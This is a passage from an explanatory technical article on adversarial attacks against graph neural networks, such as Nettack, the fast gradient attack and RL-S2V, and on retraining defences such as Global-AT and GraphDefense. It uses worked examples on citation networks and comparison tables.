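# Adversarial training for graph neural networks: retraining on perturbed graphs and its limits

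## What does an attack on a graph neural network change?

A graph neural network is a machine learning model for data about connected items, such as papers that cite other papers or bank accounts that exchange money. To classify an item, the model combines the item's own attributes with those of the items around it. The extra information usually improves the classification, but it also means an attacker can target the connections as well as the attributes. For example, a fraudster who cannot alter what a bank knows about an account may still be able to alter which accounts it exchanges money with.

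Adversarial training is one defence. Developers attack their own model during training and fit it to the altered graphs so that it gives the right answer on those as well. The method comes from image classification. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) called it one of the few defences that work for image classification, but said it had not yet been shown to work against changes to a graph's structure.

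### Classifying papers by their citations

A graph consists of nodes and edges, which join pairs of nodes. The usual small example is Cora, a citation network. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) used it as a test case, and many later studies of attacks use it too. Its nodes are 2,708 papers and its edges are 5,429 citation links. Each paper belongs to one of 7 classes and has 1,433 features that describe the words in it.

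Two matrices hold this information. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per paper, with a 1 where two papers are linked and a 0 everywhere else. Kipf and Welling ignored the direction of citations, so A is symmetric. The feature matrix X has one row per paper and one column per feature. Node classification means predicting the class of every node from A, X and the known classes of a few nodes. On Cora, 20 papers per class have known classes, or 140 in all, about 5% of the network.

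Kipf and Welling's model, the two-layer graph convolutional network (GCN), is the one that most studies attack first:

Z = softmax( Â σ( Â X W₁ ) W₂ )

Â is A with an edge added from every node to itself and the entry for nodes u and v then divided by √(dᵤdᵥ), where dᵤ is the number of edges at u, including the self-edge. Multiplying X by Â replaces each paper's features with a weighted sum of its own features and its neighbours'. The weight matrix W₁ turns each sum into a shorter list of hidden values, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that sets negative values to zero. The second Â combines each paper's hidden values with its neighbours' in the same way, W₂ turns the result into one score per class, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Each row of Z therefore holds one paper's probabilities for the 7 classes. Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ to lower the cross-entropy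 loss, which is the sum of −ln(probability of the correct class) over the labelled papers.

A node's neighbours contribute a great deal to accuracy. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer GCN reached 79.8% accuracy, compared with 55.9% for a two-layer network that ignored the graph.

Each multiplication by Â moves information across one edge. The formula multiplies by Â twice, so a prediction depends only on papers at most two links (or "hops") away. More generally, after k rounds of mixing, a node has taken in information from its k-hop neighbourhood (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*).

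The effect of a changed edge has the same limit. Suppose an attacker adds an edge between papers u and v. The entry of Â for that pair becomes nonzero, and because both papers gain a neighbour, the weight of every other edge at u or v falls slightly. The first multiplication therefore changes the hidden values of u, v and their direct neighbours, and the second carries the changes one link further. Papers more than two links from both u and v keep exactly the same prediction, as long as W₁ and W₂ stay the same.

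Adding one edge affects a node less when the node already has many. For example, a paper might have two neighbours, each with two links. If an attacker connects it to another paper that already had two links, the weights in its new sum are 0.25 for itself, 0.29 for each old neighbour and 0.25 for the new one. The new neighbour therefore supplies a little under a quarter of the total weight. If the paper had 50 such neighbours to begin with, the new one would supply less than 2%.

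### What the attacker may change, and when

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) presented the first study of attacks on graph neural networks in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. They did not consider the outcome obvious in advance. A prediction based on many nodes jointly might be harder to change than one based on a single input, but information flowing along edges might also spread the effect of one manipulation to many places. Their attack, Nettack, sharply reduced accuracy on the attacked nodes after only a few changes.

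Structure attacks change the adjacency matrix A, while feature attacks change the node feature matrix X. On Cora, a structure attack adds or deletes a citation link, and a feature attack edits the words of a paper. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) also lists attacks that insert fake nodes and link them to real ones. Defenders can choose what to perturb too, and *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes adversarial training methods that perturb node features, model weights or edges. Gosch and colleagues consider only attackers who insert or delete edges.

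An attack may aim at one node or at many. Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target node, whose predicted class the attacker tries to change, from the attacker nodes, which the attacker can edit. In a direct attack, the attacker edits the target itself. In an influencer attack, the attacker can't edit the target and works through other nodes. For example, a fraudster might hijack a few accounts to change how another account is classified. Attacks on a model's overall performance came slightly later, according to *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018). The word "targeted" can mislead readers who come from image research, where it describes an attack that forces a particular wrong label (Xu, Ma and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). On graphs, it usually means that the attack aims at chosen nodes, regardless of which wrong label they receive.

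An evasion attack edits the graph after training, so the weights stay fixed and the model classifies the edited graph. A poisoning attack edits the graph before training, so the model learns its weights from the edited graph. The two-hop limit holds only for evasion, because poisoning also changes W₁ and W₂, which can in principle change any prediction in the graph. Adversarial training, as Gosch and colleagues define it, is meant to defend against evasion attacks.

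Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, measured evasion and poisoning attacks under the same conditions. On Cora, they selected sets of 50 nodes that an undefended GCN had classified correctly, and allowed one edge change per target node. Six published attacks caused errors on 26 to 32% of these nodes by evasion and 29 to 33% by poisoning. A baseline that chose edges from node degrees and features alone caused errors on 13% and 15% respectively. These rates do not describe Cora as a whole, because each set deliberately included ten nodes that the model had only just classified correctly and ten of the best-connected nodes, which are harder to attack successfully. Some of the extra errors after poisoning may come from the retraining itself, which can change the prediction for a borderline node without any attack.

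Finally, attackers differ in what they know. Jin and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has the model's weights, the training data and the labels. A gray-box attacker has the data and labels but not the weights, and typically trains a surrogate model to study in place of the real one. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the training labels and can only query the model and look at its outputs. In adversarial training the developer is also the attacker, so full knowledge is the natural assumption.

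### Budgets

An attacker with unlimited edits could replace the graph, so every threat model sets a budget, which limits how many changes the attacker may make. Zügner and colleagues count each edge added or deleted and each feature flipped as one change, and the total may not exceed Δ.

A global budget limits the total number of changes across the whole graph, while a local budget limits the number of changes to each node's edges. If the attacker edits only edges, the set of permitted graphs, B(G), contains every graph that differs from the original graph G in at most Δ edges overall and, where local budgets apply, in at most Δᵢ edges at each node i.

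Researchers often express a global budget as a percentage of the edges. On Cora, 5% of 5,429 links comes to 271 changes, in a network where the average paper has about four links. A global budget alone allows the attacker to make dozens of those changes to a single paper's links. Gosch and colleagues found that attacks with only a global budget do concentrate their changes on particular nodes, and that many of the nodes whose predictions flipped had gained more edges than they originally had neighbours. On most of their datasets, they set the local budget at half the node's number of links, rounded down, so a paper with four links can have two changes and a paper with one link can have none.

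### Training on the worst permitted graph

The mathematical form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked on image classifiers. Researchers already knew that a change too small for a person to notice could make such a classifier fail. In a well-known example that Xu and colleagues reproduce, a faint pattern laid over a photograph of a panda leads the network to label it a gibbon. Ordinary training looks for weights θ with a low average loss. Mądry and colleagues let an adversary alter each image first:

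min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ a change to its pixels, S the set of permitted changes, L the loss and E the average over all images. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the permitted change that most raises the current model's loss, and the outer minimisation is training, which searches for weights that keep the loss low under that change. They carried out the attack by moving the pixels step by step in the direction that raised the loss, bringing the change back inside S whenever it fell outside. Their best network for handwritten digits had a robust accuracy (the share of inputs it classifies correctly after an attack) of more than 89% against the strongest attacks they tried, compared with 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of objects.

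This objective is attractive partly because a small loss at the true maximum guarantees that no permitted change can fool the model. In practice, a search algorithm finds only an approximate maximum, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the search. To support their search, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of five images, and the runs ended at very similar losses. This suggests that gradient-based attacks would not find changes with a much higher loss, although isolated ones could still exist. The experiment perturbed pixels, so the result may not hold for changes to a graph's edges.

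For graphs, Gosch and colleagues write the objective as follows:

min over θ of [ max over G′ ∈ B(G) of Σᵢ ℓ( f(G′; θ)ᵢ , yᵢ ) ]

G′ is a perturbed graph, a copy of G in which the attacker has made some permitted changes. f(G′; θ)ᵢ is the model's prediction for node i on that copy, yᵢ is the node's label, ℓ is the loss, and the sum runs over the labelled nodes. Solving the problem exactly is infeasible, so training alternates between attacking the current model to obtain a perturbed graph and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on that graph. Each training step needs a new attack because the previous graph may no longer be the worst one for the updated weights.

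In the objective for images, the maximum is inside the average, so each image gets its own worst change. In the graph version, the maximum is outside the sum, so a single perturbed graph has to do as much total damage as possible to all the labelled nodes, using one shared budget. Making a separate perturbed graph for each target node moves the maximum back inside the sum. With the same set of permitted graphs, this is the harsher test, because the worst graph for a given node damages that node at least as much as a graph chosen to damage all the nodes together. *AdvSynGNN* (2026) uses this form. Its objective is an average of worst-case losses, where each worst case is taken over the changes to the adjacency matrix that a generator can produce.

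### How graphs differ from pictures

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only add or remove a whole edge. The gradient of the loss with respect to an entry of A describes the effect of a tiny change to that entry, which the attacker cannot make. Trying every combination of changes is feasible only for the smallest budgets. Cora has 3,665,278 pairs of papers that the attacker could link or unlink, so a budget of two changes already gives about 6.7 trillion combinations. Practical attacks therefore use approximations, such as treating the gradient as a rough guide to the best edge to change.

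Nodes in a graph also affect each other's classification, whereas altering one photograph has no effect on how a trained classifier labels the next. An edge added to make the model misclassify one paper changes the inputs for every node within two hops of the edge's ends, which may help or harm the classification of those other nodes. This is one reason why a single graph perturbed to cause errors across all the labelled nodes differs from a collection of graphs that are each perturbed to cause an error on one node.

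The most troublesome difference is that it is hard to tell whether a change to a graph preserves its meaning. Mądry and colleagues chose S to contain images that look alike to a person, which justifies keeping the label y after the change. Nobody can check a graph of several thousand nodes by eye, so Zügner and colleagues proposed substitutes. They accepted only changes that a statistical test could not detect in the distribution of links per node, and they also tried to preserve which features occur together.

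Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, doubted that such checks protect the meaning. They pointed out that repeatedly swapping the endpoints of two edges can rewire a graph completely without changing the distribution of links. They then generated artificial two-class graphs using a recipe that sets how often nodes link within and between classes. Because they knew the recipe, they could calculate a node's most probable class after any edit. For a majority of nodes, the budgets in common use permitted many graphs in which that class had changed. In such cases, all the graph neural networks they tested often kept predicting the old class, which they called over-robustness. The artificial graphs are a simplification, but they report similar patterns on real datasets, where no such recipe is available.

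The min-max objective keeps the label yᵢ fixed however the attacker changes the graph. If an edit changes a node's most plausible label, training on the edited graph teaches the model a wrong answer. Nodes with few links are the most exposed, since two deletions disconnect a paper that has only two links.

### Test nodes inside or outside the training graph

In the transductive setting, the test nodes are part of the training graph, so the model sees their features and edges during training but not their labels. Kipf and Welling's experiments on Cora are of this type. In the inductive setting, the test nodes arrive only after training. Bahi gives the example of a payment network that continuously adds accounts. A transductive model would have to be retrained, or at least run again, each time, whereas an inductive model has learned a rule that applies to any new account.

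Evasion attacks don't fit the transductive setting well. Zügner and colleagues observed that a transductive model normally trains on the same graph it will classify, so a realistic attacker would be poisoning the training data. Gosch and colleagues, in their paper on adversarial training, add that a graph that changes after training is, strictly speaking, an inductive problem in which the attacker is the only source of change. Earlier work on adversarial training nevertheless tested evasion in the transductive setting, which distorted the results.

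Much of that work also used self-training, which helps when labels are scarce. A first model is trained in the ordinary way on the known labels, then predicts a class for every unlabelled node. A second model starts from fresh random weights and trains on both the known labels and these predictions, called pseudo-labels, treating them all as true. On Cora this raises the number of labels from 140 to 2,708, of which 2,568 are the first model's predictions, some of them wrong. The min-max objective gains a second sum, over the unlabelled nodes, with pseudo-labels in place of yᵢ. In the transductive setting those nodes include the test nodes, and the first model predicts their classes on the clean graph, before any attack.

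## How is a perturbed graph made for one node?

An attacker perturbs a graph for one target node by searching for a few edge changes that cause the model to misclassify that node. An exhaustive search is rarely feasible, so practical attacks usually choose one change at a time. Three early examples, the fast gradient attack, Nettack and RL-S2V, come from different attack families and differ mainly in how they estimate the effect of a change.

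### A node with two neighbours

An invented example is small enough to work by hand. Suppose a model gives each node a score of (1 − β) times its own feature plus β times the mean of its neighbours' features, so β sets how much the neighbours count. A positive score means class A. Node v belongs to class A, has feature 0.5, and has two neighbours with features +1 and −1. With β = 0.8, its score is

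0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = +0.10

and the model classifies it correctly.

Now suppose an attacker can change one of v's links. Adding a link to another node with feature −1 lowers the neighbours' mean from 0 to −1/3, and the score falls to −0.17. Deleting the link to the +1 neighbour leaves −1 as the only neighbour, and the score falls to −0.70. Either edit changes the predicted class. An attacker allowed to make either edit would choose the deletion because it lowers the score much further, while one who can only add links would choose the addition. The perturbed graph therefore depends on which edits are permitted as well as on the model.

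### The fast gradient attack

In ordinary training, the developer computes how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, kept the weights fixed and computed how the loss responds to a small change in each entry of the adjacency matrix A. They used the loss of the target node t alone:

Lₜ = −ln(probability of t's correct class),  gᵢⱼ = ∂Lₜ / ∂Aᵢⱼ

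The attack then runs as follows:

1. Train a GCN on the clean graph.
2. Compute the gradient for every pair of nodes, averaging gᵢⱼ and gⱼᵢ because the links have no direction.
3. Discard the pairs that can't change in the useful direction. A positive gradient means that adding a link would raise the loss, which is no help if the two nodes already have one. A negative gradient calls for a deletion, which requires an existing link.
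4. Flip the remaining pair with the largest gradient, ignoring its sign.
5. Recompute the gradients on the altered graph and repeat until the budget runs out.

In the example, the gradient badly misjudges the effect of changing a whole edge. Suppose each of v's links has a strength between 0 and 1, and the neighbours' mean is weighted by these strengths. The slope of v's score with respect to the strength of its link to a node with feature x is β(x − m)/n, where n is v's number of links and m is its neighbours' current mean. Here n = 2 and m = 0, so the slope is +0.40 for the existing +1 neighbour and −0.40 for the unlinked −1 node. The gradient therefore predicts that deleting the first link and adding the second would each lower the score by 0.40, and the fast gradient attack ranks the two edits equally. The deletion actually lowers the score by 0.80, three times as much as the addition,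 which lowers it by 0.27.

Zügner and colleagues found the same weakness when they plotted gradients against the actual change in loss. The gradient often predicted the change poorly, and sometimes its sign was wrong.

To compute these gradients, the attacker needs the graph, the node features, the target's label and the weights of either the real model or a surrogate.

Each edit requires computing a gradient over every pair of nodes, which is fast on a small graph but slow on a large one. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, described a very similar attack, GradArgmax, and noted that its computation grows at least with the square of the number of nodes. One of their test graphs, a day of transactions on an e-commerce site, has 2.4 million nodes and about 2.8 trillion pairs, compared with 3.7 million pairs in Cora. Limiting the attack to the target's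 own links avoids most of this work, since only one row of the matrix is then needed.

### Nettack

Zügner and colleagues avoided the gradient for edges altogether. Nettack makes each candidate change on a simplified model and calculates the result exactly. The simplified model is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function σ between the layers. The two weight matrices then merge into a single matrix W, and the class scores become Â²XW. For a target node v, the attacker wants to maximise

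(highest score of any wrong class) − (score of the correct class)

which is positive once the surrogate misclassifies v. The attacker computes this value for every permitted edge change, makes the change that gives the highest value, and repeats until the budget runs out. Nettack can also flip node features in the same loop, choosing whichever edge or feature change scores higher.

In the example, this procedure compares −0.17 with −0.70 and deletes the link to the +1 neighbour.

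Exact scoring is affordable because very little has to be recalculated. XW stays the same when only edges change, and v's scores depend on a single row of Â². Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of that row in constant time after an edge change, so the attacker never has to multiply the matrices again. The running time grows in proportion to

Δ × a × (N × t + D)

where Δ is the budget, a is the number of nodes the attacker can edit, N is the number of nodes in the graph, t is the size of the target's two-hop neighbourhood and D is the number of features. In a direct attack, a is 1. Even so, when Chen and colleagues timed both attacks on Cora, Nettack took considerably longer than the fast gradient attack. They blamed the checks that Nettack makes on the degree distribution before it scores an edge.

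A node's degree is its number of links. In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree x falls roughly as x^−α, a pattern known as a power law. Nettack estimates the exponent α for the original graph, for the altered graph and for the two lists of degrees combined. It then compares how well the data fit one shared exponent with how well they fit two separate ones:

Λ = 2 × (log-likelihood with two exponents − log-likelihood with one)

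The degree test accepts an edge change only if Λ stays below about 0.004. This threshold is deliberately strict, so two independent samples from the same power law would fail it 95% of the time. A graph with a few altered edges can still pass because nearly all its degrees are unchanged. Zügner and colleagues later corrected a sign error in the likelihood formula, in both the paper and the code, so some early experiments may have used a slightly different test.

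To run Nettack, the attacker needs the graph, the features and enough labels to train the surrogate, but not the real model's weights. Nettack calculates the effect of its edits exactly only for the surrogate, so they might not work on the real model, but they did in the original experiments. Zügner and colleagues allowed as many edits for each target node as its degree plus two, altered the graph, and then trained an ordinary GCN on it. On Cora-ML, a citation network similar to Cora, the share of target nodes that the GCN classified correctly fell from 90% to 1%. Nettack worked even when the attacker saw only the 10% of the graph nearest the target.

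### RL-S2V

The fast gradient attack and Nettack both need access to the weights of either the real model or a surrogate. RL-S2V, which Dai and colleagues proposed, can work from the real model's predicted labels alone.

It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. The program starts with the clean graph and a target node, and each action adds or deletes one edge. After a fixed number of edits, it receives a reward of +1 if the model misclassifies the target and −1 if it does not. Earlier edits earn nothing by themselves. From many such attempts, the program learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the final reward from making edit a on the partly altered graph s and then choosing the best edits afterwards:

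Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the graph after the edit, and a′ is a possible next edit. At each step, the attacker picks the edit with the highest Q. In principle, the attacker can therefore choose an edit that does little immediately but makes a later one effective. An attack that always takes the best immediate change would miss such an edit.

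Comparing every pair of nodes would again be too slow, so RL-S2V chooses one end of the edge and then the other. On Cora, this requires about 5,400 node scores over two rounds instead of 3.7 million pair scores. A graph neural network called structure2vec turns the graph into the numbers used to compute Q.

The label-only reward carries less information than a gradient or a score. In the example, the program would receive +1 for both the graph scoring −0.17 and the graph scoring −0.70, so the reward would not favor either one. If the attacker can also see the model's confidence, it can use the loss as the reward instead.

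Once the program has learned Q, the computation for an attack grows only with the number of nodes plus the number of edges. Learning Q takes additional computation, because the program must query the model about many altered graphs. Dai and colleagues spread that computation across all target nodes by training a single Q function for them. They then used it on 500 Cora papers that the program had never queried the model about, allowing one deleted link per paper. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 75.0%. Random deletions lowered it to 78.4% and an exhaustive search lowered it to 70.8%, so the learned Q function did about half the possible damage.

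### Editing the target or its neighbours

In the invented example, only v's own links affect its score, because the model averages over neighbours once. A two-layer GCN averages twice, so an attacker can also change the target's score by editing a neighbour's links. If u is a neighbour of the target, linking u to a paper from another class changes u's hidden values, and the second layer passes part of that change to the target. The target's own links stay the same, which makes the attack harder to notice.

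Indirect edits are weaker because the change is diluted twice. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) gives a theoretical argument that changing the target's own links does more harm than changing links further away. Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack control of five of the target's neighbours instead of the target itself. The GCN still classified 67% of the targets on Cora-ML correctly, compared with 1% after direct edits. Linking the target to random nodes of other classes did slightly more damage, leaving 61% correct. The indirect attacker also needed to see more of the graph than the direct attacker, and succeeded only with about 75% of it visible.

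A larger budget makes up for some of this weakness. In their 2018 experiments, Chen and colleagues allowed up to 20 changed links per target and retrained the GCN on each altered graph. They tested randomly chosen nodes and hubs, the 40 nodes with the most links. Besides Cora, they used Pol.Blogs, a network of 1,490 political blogs with an average of about 26 links each. The table gives the share of targets that each attack moved to a wrong class, with the average number of links changed in brackets, counting each failure as 20.

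| Attack | Cora, random targets | Cora, hubs | Pol.Blogs, random targets | Pol.Blogs, hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient, direct | 100% (3.2) | 87% (6.6) | 86% (8.8) | 45% (15.3) |
| Fast gradient, indirect | 88% (6.8) | 55% (14.4) | 26% (17.6) | 5% (19.7) |
| Nettack | 93% (6.1) | 86% (8.6) | 83% (11.9) | 10% (19.0) |
| Random edits | 6% (17.0) | 5% (18.3) | 0% (20.0) | 0% (20.0) |

Indirect edits needed about twice as many changes as direct ones on Cora and mostly failed on the denser blog network. Random edits did poorly, which shows that the choice of links matters far more than their number. A developer making graphs for training has little reason to use indirect edits unless the model will face attackers who can't edit the target directly.

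### Why nodes with few links flip first

The same table shows that hubs are harder to attack than other nodes, since each link supplies only a small part of their input. Suppose v had 50 neighbours in the example, half with feature +1 and half with −1. Its score would again be +0.10, but one extra −1 neighbour would lower it only to +0.08. The attacker would need eight additions or six deletions to change the class, whereas a single addition or deletion is enough when v has two neighbours.

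The new neighbour's degree matters too, because the scaling in Â depends on the degrees of both linked nodes. If the target has three links after the edit, a new neighbour with no other links enters its sum with weight 0.35, while one with 99 links enters with weight 0.05. *Structack* (2021) identifies this scaling as the main reason well-connected nodes have less influence on their neighbours and poorly connected ones are better choices for an attacker's new links. It also suggests linking nodes that are far apart in the graph, because they are more likely to belong to different communities.

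In several experiments, targets with a higher degree were harder to attack. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the smallest number of edits its attack needed rose with degree on Cora and Citeseer, another citation network. *Cluster Attack* (2021), which links targets to fake nodes, generally succeeded less often on targets with more neighbours. In the tests by Zügner and colleagues, the effect was small because the budget grew with the target's degree. After the attack, the GCN correctly classified 0.3% of targets with one to five links and 5% of those with over 100. Ngo and colleagues, who attacked undefended models, found error rates of 5 to 28% among the best-connected nodes. They suggested that future defences might concentrate on nodes with few links.

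Some nodes with few links are robust, however. In their study of over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues measured how many edits a GCN's predictions could withstand on Cora-ML, with the test nodes absent during training. The median node with a single link withstood more than ten. They attributed the model's vulnerability to the least robust quarter of nodes. These counts depend on the attack, because an attack that misses the best edits makes a node seem more robust than it is. Still, judging by these counts, a developer with a budget of one or two edits will find no successful attack for some poorly connected nodes.

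### Success with one changed link

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Can Adversarial Network Attack be Defended?*, compared all three attacks with one changed link per target, before they tested any defence. They averaged the success rates over Pol.Blogs, Cora and Citeseer:

| Attack | Targets misclassified |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient attack | 66.27% |
| Nettack | 49.18% |
| RL-S2V | 9.17% |

They judged RL-S2V too weak to be worth defending against and left it out of their retraining experiments.

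RL-S2V's low success rate may be due more to the edits it was permitted than to the method itself. Chen and colleagues let the fast gradient attack add or delete any of the target's own links, but did not state which edits they allowed RL-S2V to make. In the original node classification tests, Dai and colleagues let it delete only one link, within two hops of the target. On 1,000 Cora papers, RL-S2V then lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 71.2%. Trying every permitted deletion lowered it to 70.7%, a drop equal to about 13% of the papers that the model had classified correctly. If Chen and colleagues used the same rule in their 2019 comparison, a success rate of 9.17% would be fairly close to the most that any attack could achieve.

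In the invented example, a deletion did more damage than an addition because v had only one helpful neighbour to lose. A paper with four links to its own class still has three after a deletion, while an attacker who can add a link has about 2,700 other papers to choose from. A budget of one edit also removes any benefit from planning a sequence of edits, which was the purpose of using reinforcement learning.

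The fast gradient attack's lead over Nettack is less certain than the two figures suggest. Zügner and colleagues had found Nettack stronger than a simpler gradient attack, which left 3% of targets correctly classified on Cora-ML and 41% on Pol.Blogs, compared with 1% and 6% for Nettack. Each group found that its own method performed best. In the independent comparison by Ngo and colleagues, one edit after training caused errors on 27.9% of Cora targets with the fast gradient attack and 29.6% with Nettack. On Citeseer the rates were 25.5% and 28.1%. These differences are small, and both attacks did much less damage than in the 2019 paper, probably in part because Ngo and colleagues deliberately included well-connected nodes among their targets.

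The two attacks differ far more on graphs where linked nodes usually belong to different classes. On two such graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon, Ngo and colleagues found that the fast gradient attack caused errors on 62% of targets with one edit, compared with 2 to 3% for Nettack and 22 to 25% for their simple baseline. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* suggests a theoretical reason why results from citation networks may not apply to these graphs. An effective attack mostly links the target to nodes of other classes if neighbours usually share a class, but otherwise the best edit depends on the degrees of both nodes, and for two well-connected nodes it can be a link within the same class.

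## How is the model retrained on perturbed graphs, and what did that gain?

Once an attack has found edge changes that cause errors, the developer has to turn them into training data. Early methods for graphs differed in how they combined the changes found for different nodes, and in whether they attacked the model again as training changed it.

### What retraining does to one weight

The effect of retraining is easy to follow in the invented model from the previous section because it has a single weight, β, which sets how much a node's neighbours count. Node v has feature 0.5 and neighbours with features +1 and −1, and a positive score means class A. With β = 0.8, v scored +0.10 on the clean graph and −0.17 after an attacker linked it to another node with feature −1.

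Suppose the developer trains on the graph with the added link and still labels v as class A. Its score there is

0.5 × (1 − β) − β/3

so lowering β by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.08. On the clean graph, the same reduction raises v's score by only 0.05. Both graphs push β down, but the perturbed one pushes harder. If retraining moves β from 0.8 to 0.55, the score on the perturbed graph becomes

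0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 × (−1/3) = +0.04

and v survives the added edge. It would still not survive losing its link to the +1 neighbour, which gives a score of −0.325.

The new weight applies to every node, including those whose correct classification depends more on their neighbours than v's does. Take a node w, also in class A, with feature −0.5 and neighbours +1, +1 and −1. It scores +0.17 when β is 0.8 and −0.04 when β is 0.55, so retraining causes an error on w even though w was not attacked. The model classifies w correctly only if β is above 0.6 and the attacked v correctly only if β is below 0.6, so no single value works for both. A real GCN has thousands of weights and more ways to satisfy both nodes, but the same conflict can arise, which is one reason to keep some unattacked nodes in the training data.

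### A separate graph for each node

The most direct way to use an attack such as Nettack is to perturb the graph separately for each labelled node and measure the model's error on that node in the resulting graph. This corresponds to the version of the training objective in which each node has its own worst-case perturbation.

Feng, He and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Adversarial Training*, ruled this out because a graph with N nodes would need N perturbed graphs, which they thought would take too much memory. On Cora, 2,708 full adjacency matrices would contain about 20 billion entries. Storing only the changed edges would avoid most of that. The computation is harder to avoid, because the attack has to run once for each node and the model has to make a separate prediction on each graph. Feng and colleagues perturbed the node features of a single graph instead.

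Separate graphs are the natural choice when the model classifies whole graphs, such as molecules, because each training example is already a graph. Tang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Hierarchical Graph Pooling Neural Networks*, attacked models of this kind. On a set of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, their attack lowered the accuracy of one published model from 76% to 43% and that of another from 82% to 62%. They then used their surrogate model to perturb the training graphs and retrained both models on a mixture of perturbed and original graphs. The retrained models classified perturbed test graphs much more accurately and lost little accuracy on a mixture of perturbed and original ones. However, the same surrogate produced the perturbed graphs for both training and testing, and nobody attacked the retrained models, so the experiment shows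 only that they had learned to handle the kind of changes they were trained on.

### Merging all the changes into one graph

Chen and colleagues needed only one perturbed graph for their 2019 method, Global-AT (global adversarial training). It works as follows:

1. Train a GCN on the clean graph.
2. Make a copy of the clean adjacency matrix.
3. Choose a labelled training node and run the attack on the clean graph with that node as the target. The attack returns one pair of nodes and an instruction to link them, unlink them or leave them alone.
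4. Make that change in the copy.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other labelled training node. The attack always runs on the clean graph, and all the changes accumulate in the same copy.
6. Train the GCN on the finished copy.

Chen and colleagues trained on 267 labelled nodes in Cora, so the merged graph contained at most 267 changes, equal to about 5% of its links. Pol.Blogs, the network of political blogs, had 121 labelled nodes and more than 19,000 links, so the changes equalled at most 0.6% of its links.

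The final training uses only the merged graph. Most of its links are the original ones, but the attack has targeted every labelled node, and the loss counts only labelled nodes. The model therefore gets little training on labelled nodes with unaltered links. Chen and colleagues cited earlier work on images that mixed altered and clean examples in training, but their own algorithm does not.

Merging also exposes each node to changes the attack made nearby for other nodes, whereas in a separate graph it is exposed only to the change chosen for it. Some of these nearby changes may make the node easier to classify, because each attack ran on the clean graph and ignored the others. The merged graph is therefore not the worst permitted graph for any particular node or for all of them together. The update rule also has a smaller flaw. If the attacks on two labelled nodes both link those nodes to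 each other, the rule as printed adds the link twice and leaves a 2 in a matrix that should contain only 0s and 1s.

Global-AT alters the links of labelled nodes, so an error on one of them raises the loss and training pushes the model to correct it. The victim of a poisoning attack also trains on an altered graph, but the attacker usually alters the links of a node whose label the developer does not have. An error on that node adds nothing to the loss, so training gives the model no signal to correct it.

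Target-AT (target label adversarial training) follows the same steps but attacks only the labelled nodes of one class. It suits a developer who mainly wants to protect that class, such as a bank that wants to keep fraudulent accounts from passing as honest ones. After Target-AT, the GCN was noticeably less accurate on the clean Cora and Citeseer graphs, which Chen and colleagues attributed to the decision boundary shifting to favour the protected class over the others. Global-AT mostly preserved clean accuracy and lowered the success rates of the fast gradient attack and Nettack by 18 to 25% on average, depending on the dataset.

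### Attacking a group of nodes at a time

Wang, Liu and Hsieh (2019), in *GraphDefense*, made one perturbed graph for a random group of nodes, retrained the model on it, and then drew another group. Their procedure is:

1. Train a GCN on the clean graph and use it to predict a class for every node. These predictions serve as pseudo-labels.
2. Draw two random groups of nodes, one to attack and one to leave alone.
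3. Search for a perturbed adjacency matrix A′ that raises the model's total loss on the attacked group, judged against the pseudo-labels.
4. Retrain the model to lower

   Σ over labelled nodes of ℓ(zᵢ, yᵢ) + α × Σ over both groups of ℓ(zᵢ, ŷᵢ)

   where zᵢ is the prediction for node i, yᵢ its known label, ŷᵢ its pseudo-label, and α the weight given to the pseudo-labelled nodes.
5. Return to step 2 with the retrained model, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

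Each round therefore mixes attacked nodes with clean ones, unlike the final training in Global-AT. In the loss as Wang and colleagues write it, all the predictions come from the perturbed graph, so a "clean" node is one that the attack did not target. A change meant to harm one of its neighbours may still affect it.

Wang and colleagues tried two ways of carrying out step 3. The first makes discrete edits and resembles the fast gradient attack. It computes the gradient of the group's loss for every pair of nodes, finds the most promising addition and the most promising deletion, and makes whichever has the larger gradient. The other, which they call GraphDefense, gradually adjusts the entries of the matrix in the direction that raises the loss. The entries can become fractions, exceed 1 or fall below 0. The method then blends the matrix with its transpose, which brings the strength of a link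 from u to v closer to that of the link from v to u.

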